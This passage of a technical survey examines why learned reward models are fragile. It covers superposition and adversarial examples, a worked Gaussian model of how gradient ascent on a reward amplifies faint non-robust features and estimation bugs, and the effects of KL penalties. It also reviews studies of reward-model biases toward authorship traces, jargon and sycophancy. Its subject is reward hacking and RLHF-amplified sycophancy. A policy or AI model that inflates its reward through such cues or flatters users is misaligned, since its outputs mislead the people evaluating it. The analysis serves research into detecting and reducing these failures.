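### Three features in two dimensions

Another explanation for fragility is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. For example, a network with two dimensions could represent three features, say fur, wheels and feathers, as arrows of length 1 pointing from the centre of a clock face to 12, 4 and 8. To store an image, the network scales each arrow by how strongly its feature is present, adds the arrows together, and keeps only the point where the sum ends. To read a feature back, it measures how far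 that point lies along the feature's arrow.

An image with only fur lands on the tip of the 12 o'clock arrow. The reading for fur is 1, and the readings for wheels and feathers are −½ each, because those arrows point partly the other way. If the network sets negative readings to zero, as many do, all three readings are correct. Errors appear when several features are present at once. For example, when fur and wheels are both at full strength, each gets a reading of only ½.

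In general, if feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with each direction of length 1, then

reading of feature j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ), summing over all i other than j

The sum is called interference. It stays small on ordinary inputs if most features are absent from each input. An attacker can make it large by changing many features slightly, each in the direction that adds to the sum. On the clock face, lowering wheels and feathers by 0.1 each moves the stored point 0.1 towards 12 o'clock. The network's reading for fur then rises by 0.1, although the fur hasn't changed.

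The most efficient attack also adds a little real fur. It raises the fur reading (before negative readings are set to zero) by √1.5, or about 1.22, times as much as a perturbation of the same length that changes only fur. Two-thirds of the increase comes from fur itself and one-third from interference. If n feature directions are spread evenly over m dimensions, the multiplier is √(n/m) and the share due to interference is 1 − m/n. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, interference would account for 80% of the increase.

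### Attacks that exploit the overlap

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first reported a link between superposition and vulnerability to adversarial attacks. As superposition formed in the paper's small networks, their vulnerability more than tripled, closely tracking the number of features per dimension.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended this work in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Their toy network receives 100 numbers, compresses them into 20 and is trained to reconstruct the original 100. They trained 30 versions on data with different proportions of zeros, because more zeros lead the network to store more features. They then attacked each version with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. With the earlier paper's style of attack, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99.

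They also tested the reverse, whether adversarial training reduces superposition. It reduced the number of features per dimension, and a standard network they examined had about twice the average interference of a robust one. But the amount of superposition didn't fully explain how vulnerable networks were. Vulnerability to gradient attacks dipped when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the overlaps matters as well as their number.

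Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested the arrangement directly in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In their artificial task, each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. The network must pass this information through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. The researchers can recalculate the correct answer after any perturbation, so they never mistake a real change of class for a successful attack.

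For a linear network, they derived the perturbation δ that best favours a target class over the original one:

δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_target − w_original)

Here W maps the input into the narrow layer, and each w is the direction in that layer that the network uses to identify a class. Perturbations found by projected gradient descent matched this formula with cosine similarities from 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score about 0. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network represented the classes at right angles to each other, and all 1,000 attacks failed.

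Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, with a narrow layer inserted before the output. For each attack, they compared the side effects on classes other than the source and target with the effects predicted from the overlap between class directions. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten.

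In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, however, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note that the transformers' robustness to attack stayed low and roughly flat as the layer widened. Overlap between class directions therefore can't fully explain the vulnerability of real classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

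### What adversarial training drops

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects superposition to the distinction between robust and non-robust features. Elimadi used the same toy network, with 100 inputs and 20 dimensions, and labelled the features in advance: 30 were robust and multiplied by 6.0, and the other 70 were non-robust and multiplied by 0.2. At all four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 features labelled non-robust. At the two highest levels, a normally trained network dropped none.

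Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding non-robust features. The match is striking, but the experiment's design makes it likely. The attack's length was a tenth of the average input's, which depends mostly on the strong features. When 90% of inputs are zero, the attack's length is roughly 1, about five times a weak feature's largest possible value. The attack can therefore overwhelm any weak feature, and keeping such a feature does little to reduce the reconstruction error.

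The task also has no labels, because the network only reconstructs its input. "Non-robust" here means only that a feature is faint. Ilyas and colleagues also meant that the feature predicts something, which this experiment can't test. Elimadi acknowledges that his version of the distinction is an approximation and that the findings apply only to toy models so far.

### Tests on larger networks

Nobody knows the true list of features in a real network, so researchers estimate it, usually with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites the first one's activations as a combination of a few directions from a long learned list. Gorton and Lewis applied one to ResNet-18 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. The more robust the classifier, the more accurately the autoencoder reconstructed its activations, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. Attacked images also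 activated more directions than clean ones, averaging 351 compared with 126 in the last stage.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) used a different measure and got a different answer. It calculated how evenly a network spreads its activity over the autoencoder's directions and converted this into an effective number of features. If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should always reduce that number. Adversarial training often reduced it when the task was hard or the network small, by up to 60% on ten-class problems, but tended to increase it when the task was easy or the network large. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in the early layers and rose as much as fourfold in the deep ones.

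The two results may conflict less than they seem to, since the networks learned from different datasets and neither measure counts overlapping features directly. Bereska and colleagues recommend using their measure only for comparisons, because it depends on how well the autoencoder works. Shi and colleagues point out that Gorton and Lewis did not test other reasons why robust networks might be easier to reconstruct. They conclude that shared directions are linked to vulnerability in controlled examples, but that it remains unresolved how common or necessary the mechanism is in deep networks. That seems right, so the correlation of 0.99 in toy models is weak evidence about how much superposition matters in a large reward model.

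### Between a feature and a bug

Superposition makes it harder to sort perturbations into features and bugs. In the clock example, fur, wheels and feathers are all predictive features. Lowering wheels and feathers changes two of them, but the resulting rise in the fur reading is an error caused by how the network stores them. In Gorton and Lewis's interpretation, a new network can learn from the perturbations in the relabelling experiment because they contain interfering combinations of useful parts. This is plausible, but they did not test it against the alternative that the perturbations only add faint features of the target class.

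Feature overlap also weakens transfer as a test for separating features from bugs. Crawford and colleagues, who used this test, assumed that networks with different random starting weights rely on the same predictive features, and warned that this won't hold for every dataset. Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task shows how it can fail. When the input features were uncorrelated, each network arranged them differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data made every network arrange them in nearly the same way, 98% transferred. Both sets of attacks worked through overlap between predictive features, but a transfer test would have classified most of the first set as bugs. The risk may be smaller with real images. On CIFAR-10, the overlaps between class directions were similar across training runs, with correlations from 0.80 to 0.99.

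The data determine whether a pattern predicts the label, but whether a network learns the pattern, and how easily an attacker can manipulate it, also depends on the network. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the directions that matter for a decision, and fragile in one that doesn't. Crawford and colleagues found fragile features in a network trained on robustified images, which also suggests that fragility depends partly on the network.

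This result doesn't carry over directly to reward models, because Stevinson and colleagues measured overlap between the output directions of different classes, and a reward model has only one output. Any interference would have to arise among the features that feed into that output. It could easily arise there in pretrained language models. Llama 3 8B, for example, computes scores for more than 128,000 tokens from 4,096 dimensions. If a reward model built on such a network also represents more features than it has dimensions, a policy could raise the score by changing many features slightly, even if people care about none of the changes.

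## Theory: which directions gradient ascent on a learned reward amplifies

To predict which patterns gradient ascent will amplify, we need to know how strongly the reward model weights each one. Nobody can work that out from the training data for a large network, but Ilyas and colleagues did so for a very simple classifier. A similar calculation for a simple reward model gives how much of a policy's gain in reward comes from non-robust predictive features and how much from bugs. The numbers hold only for the simple model, but the calculation shows what matters in a real one.

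### Two ways to measure a change

In the Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues, every input has a label y of +1 or −1. Inputs follow a normal distribution with mean yμ and covariance Σ, so the two classes have the same shape and lie on opposite sides of zero. The best classifier labels an input x by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. If the coordinates vary independently, Σ⁻¹ divides each coordinate by its variance, so coordinates that vary little get large weights.

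An attacker on this classifier has a budget in ordinary Euclidean length. The classifier, in effect, measures changes in standard deviations of the data (the Mahalanobis distance). If a coordinate normally varies by only 0.1, then changing it by 0.1 costs the attacker very little, yet it moves the classifier as much as the normal variation between examples does. Ilyas and colleagues show that the classifier's vulnerability comes from this mismatch. When an attacker pays C times the squared length of each change, the classifier's loss rises by

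Σᵢ (1 + 1/(Cσᵢ² − 1))² − d

where σᵢ² is the variance of coordinate i and d is the number of coordinates. Take two coordinates with variances 1 and 0.01, and let C be 200. The extra loss is 3.01, nearly all of it from the faint coordinate. If both coordinates had a variance of 0.505, which gives the same total, the extra loss would be only 0.04. For a given total variance, an equal split is always the least vulnerable.

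### The weights of a reward model

Comparisons fit the same model. Let dᵢ be the difference between two outputs on feature i, and let y record people's choice as before (+1 for the first output). Suppose that, given y, each dᵢ is normal with mean yμᵢ and variance σᵢ², independently of the other features. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that people preferred the first output are

Σᵢ [(dᵢ + μᵢ)² − (dᵢ − μᵢ)²] / (2σᵢ²) = Σᵢ (2μᵢ/σᵢ²)·dᵢ

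The Bradley-Terry model sets these log-odds equal to the difference between the two scores. With enough data, a linear reward model therefore learns the weight

wᵢ = 2μᵢ/σᵢ²

Shrinking a feature to a tenth of its size divides both μᵢ and σᵢ by ten. The feature predicts choices as well as before, but its weight is ten times as large. The larger weight is correct, because a small feature needs a large weight to affect the score as much as a larger feature that is equally good evidence. If the network rescales the feature internally, the same factor of ten reappears through the chain rule when we differentiate the score with respect to the output.

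### A visible quality and a faint texture

Suppose the reward model has two features, a visible quality A that people care about and a faint texture B that they don't. The table shows what happens when we move an output a distance of 1 along the reward gradient.

| | A (visible quality) | B (faint texture) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, μ | 1 | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation, σ | 1 | 0.1 |
| Choices predicted by this feature alone | 84% | 84% |
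| Weight | 2 | 20 |
| Change in the feature | 0.1 | 0.995 |
| Change in standard deviations | 0.1 | 10 |
| Gain in reward | 0.2 | 19.9 |

B supplies 99% of the gain, although it predicts choices no better than A does. The score rises by about 20 points, so the reward model predicts that people would choose the new output over the old one in all but about one in 500 million comparisons. If people respond to A but not to B, they would choose the new output 55% of the time. The reward model can make this error even though its fit is correct. It predicts 92% of choices on ordinary pairs, the most that anyone could predict from these two features.

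The gradient is also at an angle of 79° to the line that joins typical rejected outputs to typical preferred ones. A rises ten times as much as B along that line, and the ratio is reversed along the gradient.

Ilyas and colleagues also worked out what adversarial training does in their model. The classifier learns the same means but behaves as if the data varied more than they do. It replaces Σ with

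½Σ + (1/λ)I + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²)

where I is the identity matrix and λ gets smaller as the permitted perturbations get larger. Setting λ to 10 corresponds to perturbations with a typical length of about 0.29. In the example, B's assumed variance then rises from 0.01 to 0.137, while A's rises only from 1 to 1.19. The weights become 1.7 for A and 1.5 for B, B's share of the reward gain falls from 99% to 43%, and the angle falls to 35°. Accuracy on ordinary pairs drops from 92% to 86%, because B was useful evidence.

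### Adding bugs

So far the reward model has had unlimited data. We now add 1,000 directions that predict nothing, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and estimate the weights from n comparisons. The simplest way is to estimate μᵢ by averaging y·dᵢ over the comparisons, then put that estimate into the weight formula. A useless direction has a true weight of zero, but its estimated weight has variance 4/(nσ²), or 400/n. Its weight therefore typically has a magnitude of about 2 when n is 100 and 0.2 when n is 10,000.

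Each of these weights is small next to B's 20, but there are 1,000 of them. The reward gained by a step along the gradient is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. A and B contribute 2² + 20² = 404, and the useless directions contribute 400,000/n on average. (Estimation error in A and B adds about 1% to their part at n = 100, and less with more data.)

| Comparisons | Squared weights, A and B | Squared weights, useless directions | Share of gain from bugs |
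|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 404 | 4,000 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 404 | 400 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 404 | 40 | 9% |

The same training method, applied to the same features, can therefore produce a policy that gains almost all its reward from bugs or almost all of it from features, depending on how much data the reward model had. If a predictive feature and k useless directions all have the same standard deviation, the ratio of feature gain to bug gain is n(μ/σ)²/k. This ratio depends only on the feature's reliability, μ/σ, and the number of comparisons per useless direction, n/k, not on how faint the feature and the useless directions are. If the useless directions are fainter than the feature, the reward model needs more comparisons to reduce the bugs' share of the gain. With a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 0.1 for the useless directions, it would need a million comparisons to reduce that share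 to 9%.

Bugs can also account for most of the total gain even when each one changes only a little. At n = 100, a step of length 1 moves B by about 3 standard deviations and a typical useless direction by only 0.3. A researcher who looked for the single pattern that changed most would find B, though B accounts for less than a tenth of the gain.

The bug share should be larger in real reward models than in the table, because they learn by logistic regression instead of by averaging. According to Liu and colleagues, the information in each comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first output wins. This is at most ¼, and it is close to zero for pairs with an obvious winner. In the example, A and B together make the winner obvious in many pairs, and p(1 − p) averages about 0.058. The variance of the error in each useless weight is then about 4.3 times as large,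 which raises the bug share at n = 10,000 from 9% to about 30%. At n = 100 there are more weights than comparisons, so logistic regression can fit every recorded choice perfectly, and its weights keep growing unless developers stop training early or penalise large weights.

### Which gains transfer

Suppose we train a second reward model on fresh comparisons and use it to score the output optimised against the first. The second model learns roughly the same weights for A and B, but its errors on the useless directions are independent of the first model's, so changes along those directions add nothing to its score on average. The average share of the gain that transfers is therefore the share that came from A and B, which is 9% at n = 100 and 91% at n = 10,000. With 1,000 useless directions, the chance errors largely cancel, and even at n = 100 the share typically varies by only about 3 percentage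 points between second models.

This is the most direct theoretical support for using transfer to tell features from bugs, but it depends on training the second reward model on fresh data. If both reward models learn from the same comparisons, they compute the same averages with the same errors, so every bug in this example transfers. An experimenter who retrained a reward model on the same comparisons would wrongly conclude that the gain came from features.

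Reward models trained on the same data can have different bugs if their random starting weights differ. Gradient descent on a linear model changes the weights only along combinations of the feature differences in its training data. With 100 comparisons and 1,002 directions, the weights keep their random starting values in about 900 dimensions. These bugs would fool one model but not others trained on the same data, as Nakkiran's non-transferring examples did. A complete test of transfer between reward models would therefore vary both the starting weights and the comparisons.

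### Is the pathwise gradient special?

Methods that use only the score might seem less likely to find a faint texture, since they never see the reward's slope. But for a smooth reward they move the policy in the same direction on average. Take a policy that outputs x = θ + sε, where θ is a mean that training can change, ε is standard normal noise and s sets the amount of noise. The score-function estimator then multiplies the reward by (x − θ)/s², and integration by parts gives

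E[r(x)·(x − θ)/s²] = E[∇r(x)]

The right-hand side is the average pathwise gradient. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) states this result for any policy that adds smooth noise from a fixed distribution to a trainable mean, and credits it to earlier work. The two estimators differ in variance.

In the example with A and B, the reward is linear, so the pathwise estimate is exactly (2, 20) every time. The score-function estimate also averages (2, 20), but its standard deviation is about 20 for A and 28 for B, even after we subtract the mean reward to reduce the noise. Averaging two samples reduces the noise in B's component to the size of the signal, while A's component takes about 100. Sampling therefore does not protect against B. A policy trained on few samples would get a usable signal about the texture (B) long before it got one about the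 visible quality (A).

The score-function estimate gets noisier as the number of directions grows. For a policy that sets all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-sized image independently, it would need roughly 3,000 samples per step to bring its noise down to the size of the gradient. This probably helps to explain why Clark and colleagues could maximise a score so much faster with reward gradients. A pathwise gradient reaches the same faint features as the score-function estimate, but sooner.

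The comparison changes if the reward is rough. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) notes that the score-function estimator usually has higher variance than the pathwise estimator, but that the pathwise estimator does badly on rough functions. Mohamed and colleagues show this with a bell-shaped function. As they narrowed the peak, the variance of the pathwise estimate rose, while the variance of the score-function estimate could fall.

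Roughness matters for bugs that are fine ripples in the score. If the reward contains a ripple proportional to sin(kx), averaging over Gaussian policy noise with standard deviation s multiplies the ripple's slope by e^(−k²s²/2), which is about 1% when ks = 3. With that much noise, both the score-function and pathwise estimators average the ripple away. A generator with little randomness doesn't get this averaging, so pathwise training can climb ripples that a noisier policy would smooth out. This effect of policy noise could be mistaken for a difference between training methods, because score-function methods need a random policy and pathwise methods don't.

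For text, the equality doesn't hold because the policy picks from a list of tokens. Asadulaev and colleagues argue that ordinary language-model training still passes approximately the same signal back through the network's attention layers. They bound the missing part by a multiple of √(H/log V), where H is the policy's entropy (its uncertainty about the next token) and V is the vocabulary size. But the signal they analyse is the derivative of the policy's own log-probabilities, weighted by each response's score. It doesn't contain the reward model's gradient, so the argument doesn't show that language models receive the gradient an attacker would use.

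### What a KL penalty changes

The usual penalty on a language model's drift from its starting point uses the KL divergence, the average log ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, taken over the new policy's outputs. If the penalty has strength 1/β, the optimal policy multiplies the starting probability of each output x by e^(βr(x)), where r(x) is the output's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

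Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this formula to predict how any measurable behaviour g will change. The average of g shifts by

Cov(g, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)] ≈ β·Cov(g, r) for small β

with the covariance and the mean both taken over the starting policy's outputs. A behaviour becomes more common if it goes along with high reward in what the policy already produces.

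Suppose the starting policy's outputs are normally distributed and vary independently on A and B, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. Each feature's covariance with the reward is wσ², which equals 2μ because the variance cancels. A shifts by 2β and B by 0.2β, which is 2β standard deviations for each. In this case, these shifts are exact for every β. Each feature supplies half of the gain in reward, whereas B supplied 99% under plain gradient ascent. The policy moves along the line from typical rejected outputs to typical preferred ones.

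The penalty has this effect because KL divergence, like the reward model, measures changes in units of standard deviation. The gradient step in the table raised A by 0.1 at a KL divergence of about 50, while the penalised optimum produces the same rise at about 0.01.

If people don't value B, half of the gain is still reward hacking. The penalty reduces the share of the gain that comes from bugs much less, from 91% to 83% at n = 100 and from 9% to 5% at n = 10,000. The useless directions in the example are as faint as B, so the penalty restrains each of them about as strongly as it restrains B, but there are 1,000 of them.

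The formula also describes only the end of training. At the start, the penalty's gradient is zero, so the first steps follow the reward alone. If training adjusts the policy's mean by small gradient steps, B approaches its final value 100 times faster than A. When B has completed 99% of its shift, A has completed less than 5%. If training stops early, the policy can therefore have a small KL divergence even when most of its gain comes from B.

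Shapira and colleagues tested the covariance prediction on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others, as predicted. Because sycophancy is a visible cue, this supports the general rule but doesn't show that it applies to faint features. Their theory also assumes a reward model trained on unlimited data, so it doesn't cover bugs caused by a small sample.

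Under strong optimisation, the average relationship between a behaviour and the reward can be a poor guide to what training will amplify. Suppose one output in 1,000 contains a trick worth 10 extra points, and β is 1. The small-β formula predicts that the trick will appear in about 1% of outputs after training, but the exact formula gives 96%. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) also treats this kind of training as an exponential reweighting, and argues that it can amplify errors when the learned reward departs from true quality. The penalty protects best against outputs that the starting policy almost never produces. At β = 1, an output with a starting probability of one in a trillion needs a reward advantage of nearly 28 points to become common.

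### What the generator can produce

Even without a KL penalty, an image generator's structure limits how training on reward gradients can change its output. The Jacobian J = ∂x/∂θ is the matrix of derivatives of the output x with respect to the parameters θ. A small gradient step changes the parameters in proportion to Jᵀ∇r and therefore the output in proportion to JJᵀ∇r. The table's result assumes that JJᵀ is the identity, which would be true if training could set every pixel directly.

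Suppose instead that the parameters affect B only a tenth as strongly as A, and that no parameter affects both. This factor of a tenth applies twice, once when the gradient passes back to the parameters and once when the parameter update changes the image, so B moves a hundredth as far as before. A and B then move by the same number of standard deviations, and B's share of the gain drops to 50%, the same as with the KL penalty. If the parameters affect B only a hundredth as strongly as A, B's share is about 1%.

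A generator that has learned to imitate real images might well have a Jacobian of this kind, since it has learned to vary images in the ways that real ones vary. For example, if a generator turns independent noise into features with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, and training only shifts the noise, then JJᵀ equals Σ exactly. But developers usually train the network's weights, which may affect faint textures more strongly. A parameter that adds the same pattern to every image could raise B very efficiently.

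*Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models* (2024) shows what can happen without this kind of restraint. Guidance adds a signal to the image at each denoising step without changing the generator's parameters. The paper considers data that lie in a flat subspace, with a linear reward that increases only at right angles to it. This is the extreme case of a faint direction, since the data don't vary along it at all. Adding the raw reward gradient pushes the average finished image out of the subspace by at least a fixed positive amount. In experiments, the paper's own form of guidance, which takes the structure of the data into account, moved images out of the subspace much less, so the effect of a reward can depend heavily on how its gradient is applied.

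### What the results assume

The weight formula holds only when the score is roughly linear in the features. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that theory in this area typically assumes linear rewards over fixed, known features. It instead studies a neural reward model that must learn one hidden direction, and finds that reweighting outputs with an imperfect reward can amplify errors from limited data. The calculation with fixed features leaves out this source of error.

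Kim and Sim also provide direct evidence that real reward models aren't linear in the image. They define sharpness as the largest drop in score that a small change of fixed size to the image can cause. A linear reward has the same sharpness for every image, but they found that sharpness varied during training and tended to be higher when other reward models gave the images lower scores. Sharpness alone doesn't distinguish features from bugs, since large weights on either increase it.

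If B's effect on the score levelled off after 3 standard deviations, B could add only 6 points, and further training would then have to raise the reward in other ways, here through A. If the effect never levelled off, B could grow until people noticed it, so some of the obvious artifacts in images from reward-trained generators may have started as faint patterns.

If the variations in A and B are correlated given the label, rather than independent, both weights shrink by the same factor and B still supplies 99% of the gain. But correlation complicates the distinction between features and bugs. Suppose B predicts nothing by itself (μ = 0) but has a correlation of 0.5 with A's random variation. The best reward model gives B a weight of −13.3, because subtracting B removes some of the noise from A, which raises accuracy from 84% to 88%. Lowering B then supplies 96% of the reward gained from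 a gradient step, even though B is uncorrelated with people's choices.

Any reward model trained on enough fresh comparisons would learn the same weight on B, even though B isn't a useful feature in this case. Goh pointed out a similar mixture, in which a robust useful feature combines with a fragile useless one. A transfer test would count the gain as coming from a feature. Researchers would have to measure B's own correlation with people's choices to find out that it predicts nothing by itself.

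The assumption that people don't value B needs the most care. If A captured everything people respond to, B would add no information beyond A, and a well-fitted reward model would give it no weight. B gets a large weight only if it correlates with something else that people value and the reward model measures badly. For instance, one of two image generators might draw hands better and also leave a faint texture in its images. A reward model that can't measure how well hands are drawn would learn to reward the texture, and a policy could then add the texture without improving the hands.

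Records of people's choices can't distinguish this case from one in which people actually like the texture, even if they couldn't say why. In both cases, B predicts choices on held-out comparisons and the gain transfers. To tell the cases apart, researchers would have to change only B in an image and ask people which version they prefer.

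## What reward models learn from preference data

A label in an image dataset records what a photograph shows, so a pattern can predict the label even if nobody can see the pattern. People make preference labels by looking at two outputs and picking one, so it isn't obvious how a pattern they can't perceive could predict their choice.

A pattern that people never mention could predict their preferences in at least three ways. It could accompany something they do see. For example, an image generator that draws hands well might also leave a faint texture in its images. The pattern could also sway people without their noticing. Or it could be something they would see if they looked for it, such as how often a text uses the word "the".

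Recorded choices don't reveal the reasons behind them. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. We can guess that the student liked the small classes and didn't care that Brown comes earlier in the alphabet. But the Bradley-Terry model treats every difference between the two options as an equally plausible reason for the choice.

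### Traces of the model that produced the output

Responses in preference datasets often come from several language models that write in recognisably different ways. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collected 11,000 responses from each of five chatbots and trained a classifier to name the source. The classifier was right on 97.1% of new responses, compared with 20% for guessing. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test with eight models, far fewer prompts and a simpler classifier. Both studies then altered the text to see which clues mattered.

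| Text given to the classifier | Sun and colleagues (guessing: 20%) | Modarres and colleagues (guessing: 12.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 81.4% |
| Formatting and punctuation removed | 95.1% | 67.0% |
| Paraphrased by a language model | 91.4% | 71.9% |
| Paraphrased, then formatting and punctuation removed | – | 55.9% |
| Words shuffled | 88.9% | – |

(When Modarres and colleagues removed formatting, they also removed capital letters and the opening and closing words, which may explain part of their larger drop.)

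Some of the clues are easy to see. Sun and colleagues could identify the chatbot 73.1% of the time from the formatting of the response alone. A reader would probably miss other clues, such as how often each chatbot uses common words. Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other four chatbots. Accuracy stayed close to 90% when Sun and colleagues shuffled the words, which destroys every sentence but leaves the word counts intact.

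A trace like this predicts people's choices only if they tend to prefer one model's responses to another's. Suppose people prefer model A's response to model B's on a share p of prompts, and a trace identifies which response is A's with accuracy a. If the errors in identification are unrelated to the choice, the trace alone predicts this share of choices:

ap + (1 − a)(1 − p)

With p at 70% and a at 97%, the share is 69%. A reward model could reach this accuracy just by recognising the author, without judging quality.

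Something similar happens with video. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examined GenAI-Bench, a benchmark of people's choices between generated videos. The names of the two generators alone predicted 74.1% of the choices. By the formula, a trace in the pixels that identified the generators 90% of the time would predict about 69% of the choices.

They also tested nine video reward models on pairs that differ in a known way. When a smaller generator had made one of the two videos, the best reward model picked the other video 89.6% of the time. When one video was a copy of the other, cut into six segments and shuffled, the best reward model picked the intact video 60.8% of the time, and six of the nine did no better than guessing. Human raters picked the intact video every time. Showing the models more frames barely helped. So a reward model can predict many of people's choices without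 detecting a fault that people find obvious, and must be relying on other features that correlate with quality. These features may be visible to people, since raters agreed 98% of the time that the smaller generator's videos were worse.

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) looked for the same effect in reward models for text. They used PRISM, a dataset in which people chose between responses from 21 language models, and trained 25 copies of a reward model on different subsets of it. Each comparison was in the training set for 20 copies and held out from the other five. This let them separate what the copies memorised about a comparison from what the copies could predict without having seen it, which is close to the distinction between a bug and a feature.

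They then tried to explain these results using 84 measured properties of the responses, such as length, politeness and emotional tone, along with facts about the users and models. The strongest factor was which models had written the responses. The copies gave higher scores to models that people usually liked, and did much worse on held-out comparisons in which a person had preferred the response from a less popular model. Accuracy dropped much less on such comparisons when they were in the training set, which suggests that the copies had learned whose responses usually win and memorised the exceptions.

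The reward models never saw the names of the language models, so they must have inferred identity, or something correlated with it, from the text. Because the analysis also included the 84 properties, identity seems to carry information that those properties miss. That information could be subtle habits of wording, or it could be real quality that none of the 84 properties measures, in which case the reward models' use of it was partly justified.

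Some of a reward model's sensitivity to authorship comes from the language model it is built on rather than from preference data. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from their own base model, whichever preference data developers use to train them. This bias may not predict people's choices. If it doesn't, it is a bug rather than a predictive feature, and reward models with the same base model will tend to share it.

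Reward models can also predict preferences from a small part of a response. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) describes reward models trained on answers written by people, either whole or cut short. Their accuracy on a benchmark's safety questions stayed between 76% and 80% regardless of how much of the answers was missing. Sun and colleagues found that the first token of a response was enough to identify the chatbot that wrote it about half the time. A reward model that does well from the opening of an answer is unlikely to be evaluating the whole argument, though a good opening may be real evidence of a good answer.

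### Changing one cue at a time

To measure how a reward model responds to a cue, researchers need pairs that differ in nothing else. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built such pairs for five cues: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness, and sycophancy. For each cue they took 100 questions and did the following:

1. Have a language model answer the question.
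2. Have a language model rewrite the answer to strengthen the cue. A plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure, for example, became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis".
3. Have it rewrite the result again, this time to take the cue back out.
4. Compare the versions from steps 2 and 3.

If a rewritten answer is compared with the original, only the rewritten one has the traces that rewriting leaves. The extra rewrite puts those traces in both versions, so a reward model can't use them to distinguish the two.

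Bharadwaj and colleagues scored the pairs with four reward models based on Gemma and Llama, all trained on the Skywork preference dataset. Three people also judged each pair, with ties allowed, and the researchers used the majority judgment. They measured skew, which is how often a reward model gave the higher score to the version with the stronger cue, and miscalibration, which is how often its ranking disagreed with the human majority.

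On average, the rankings disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs. Disagreement was highest for vagueness and jargon, at over 50%, and only 12.6% for lists, which the reward models favoured about as often as people did. Across the five cues, cue strength had a mean correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. On average, people slightly disliked responses with more of these cues, while the reward model scored them higher. This difference in direction seems more important than the paper's description of the cues as nearly three times more predictive of the model's choices than of people's, which compares only the sizes of the correlations.

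The training data help to explain why. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork comparisons, when only one answer had a list or similar structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Jargon correlated less with people's choices in the rewritten pairs, where it was isolated, than in the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people notice an isolated cue more easily. Jargon might also accompany real expertise in ordinary answers, while rewriting a plain answer adds only the jargon. In that case, jargon predicts people's choices for the same reason that a generator's faint texture might, even though anyone can see jargon.

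They also tried to repair the reward models by training them on comparisons in which the answer with the cue loses. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the cue, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original winner. They then continued training on a mix of these pairs and ordinary comparisons. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the reward models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, barely changed.

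Miscalibration fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Before the repair, the reward models had favoured sycophantic answers less often than people did, so training against sycophancy pushed them further from human preferences. With 100 pairs per cue, changes of four or five points could also be partly due to chance.

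The repair changed how the reward models treat these cues without harming general performance, which is good evidence that this treatment depends on the training data. It may also have taught the models to penalize GPT-4o's habits of wording, because only the rejected answer in each added pair had been through GPT-4o. Since both versions in the test pairs are rewrites, such a penalty can't explain the improvement on those pairs, but they couldn't reveal it either. Other repair methods try to make the whole reward model less sensitive to small changes.

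### How much weight is too much?

Skew and miscalibration depend only on which answer scores higher, so they can make a well-fitted reward model look biased. Suppose that, other things being equal, people choose an answer with a list 65.5% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the list should then be worth ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64 points. A small difference in quality could outweigh that advantage, but if two answers are otherwise identical, the one with the list will always score higher, for a skew of 100%.

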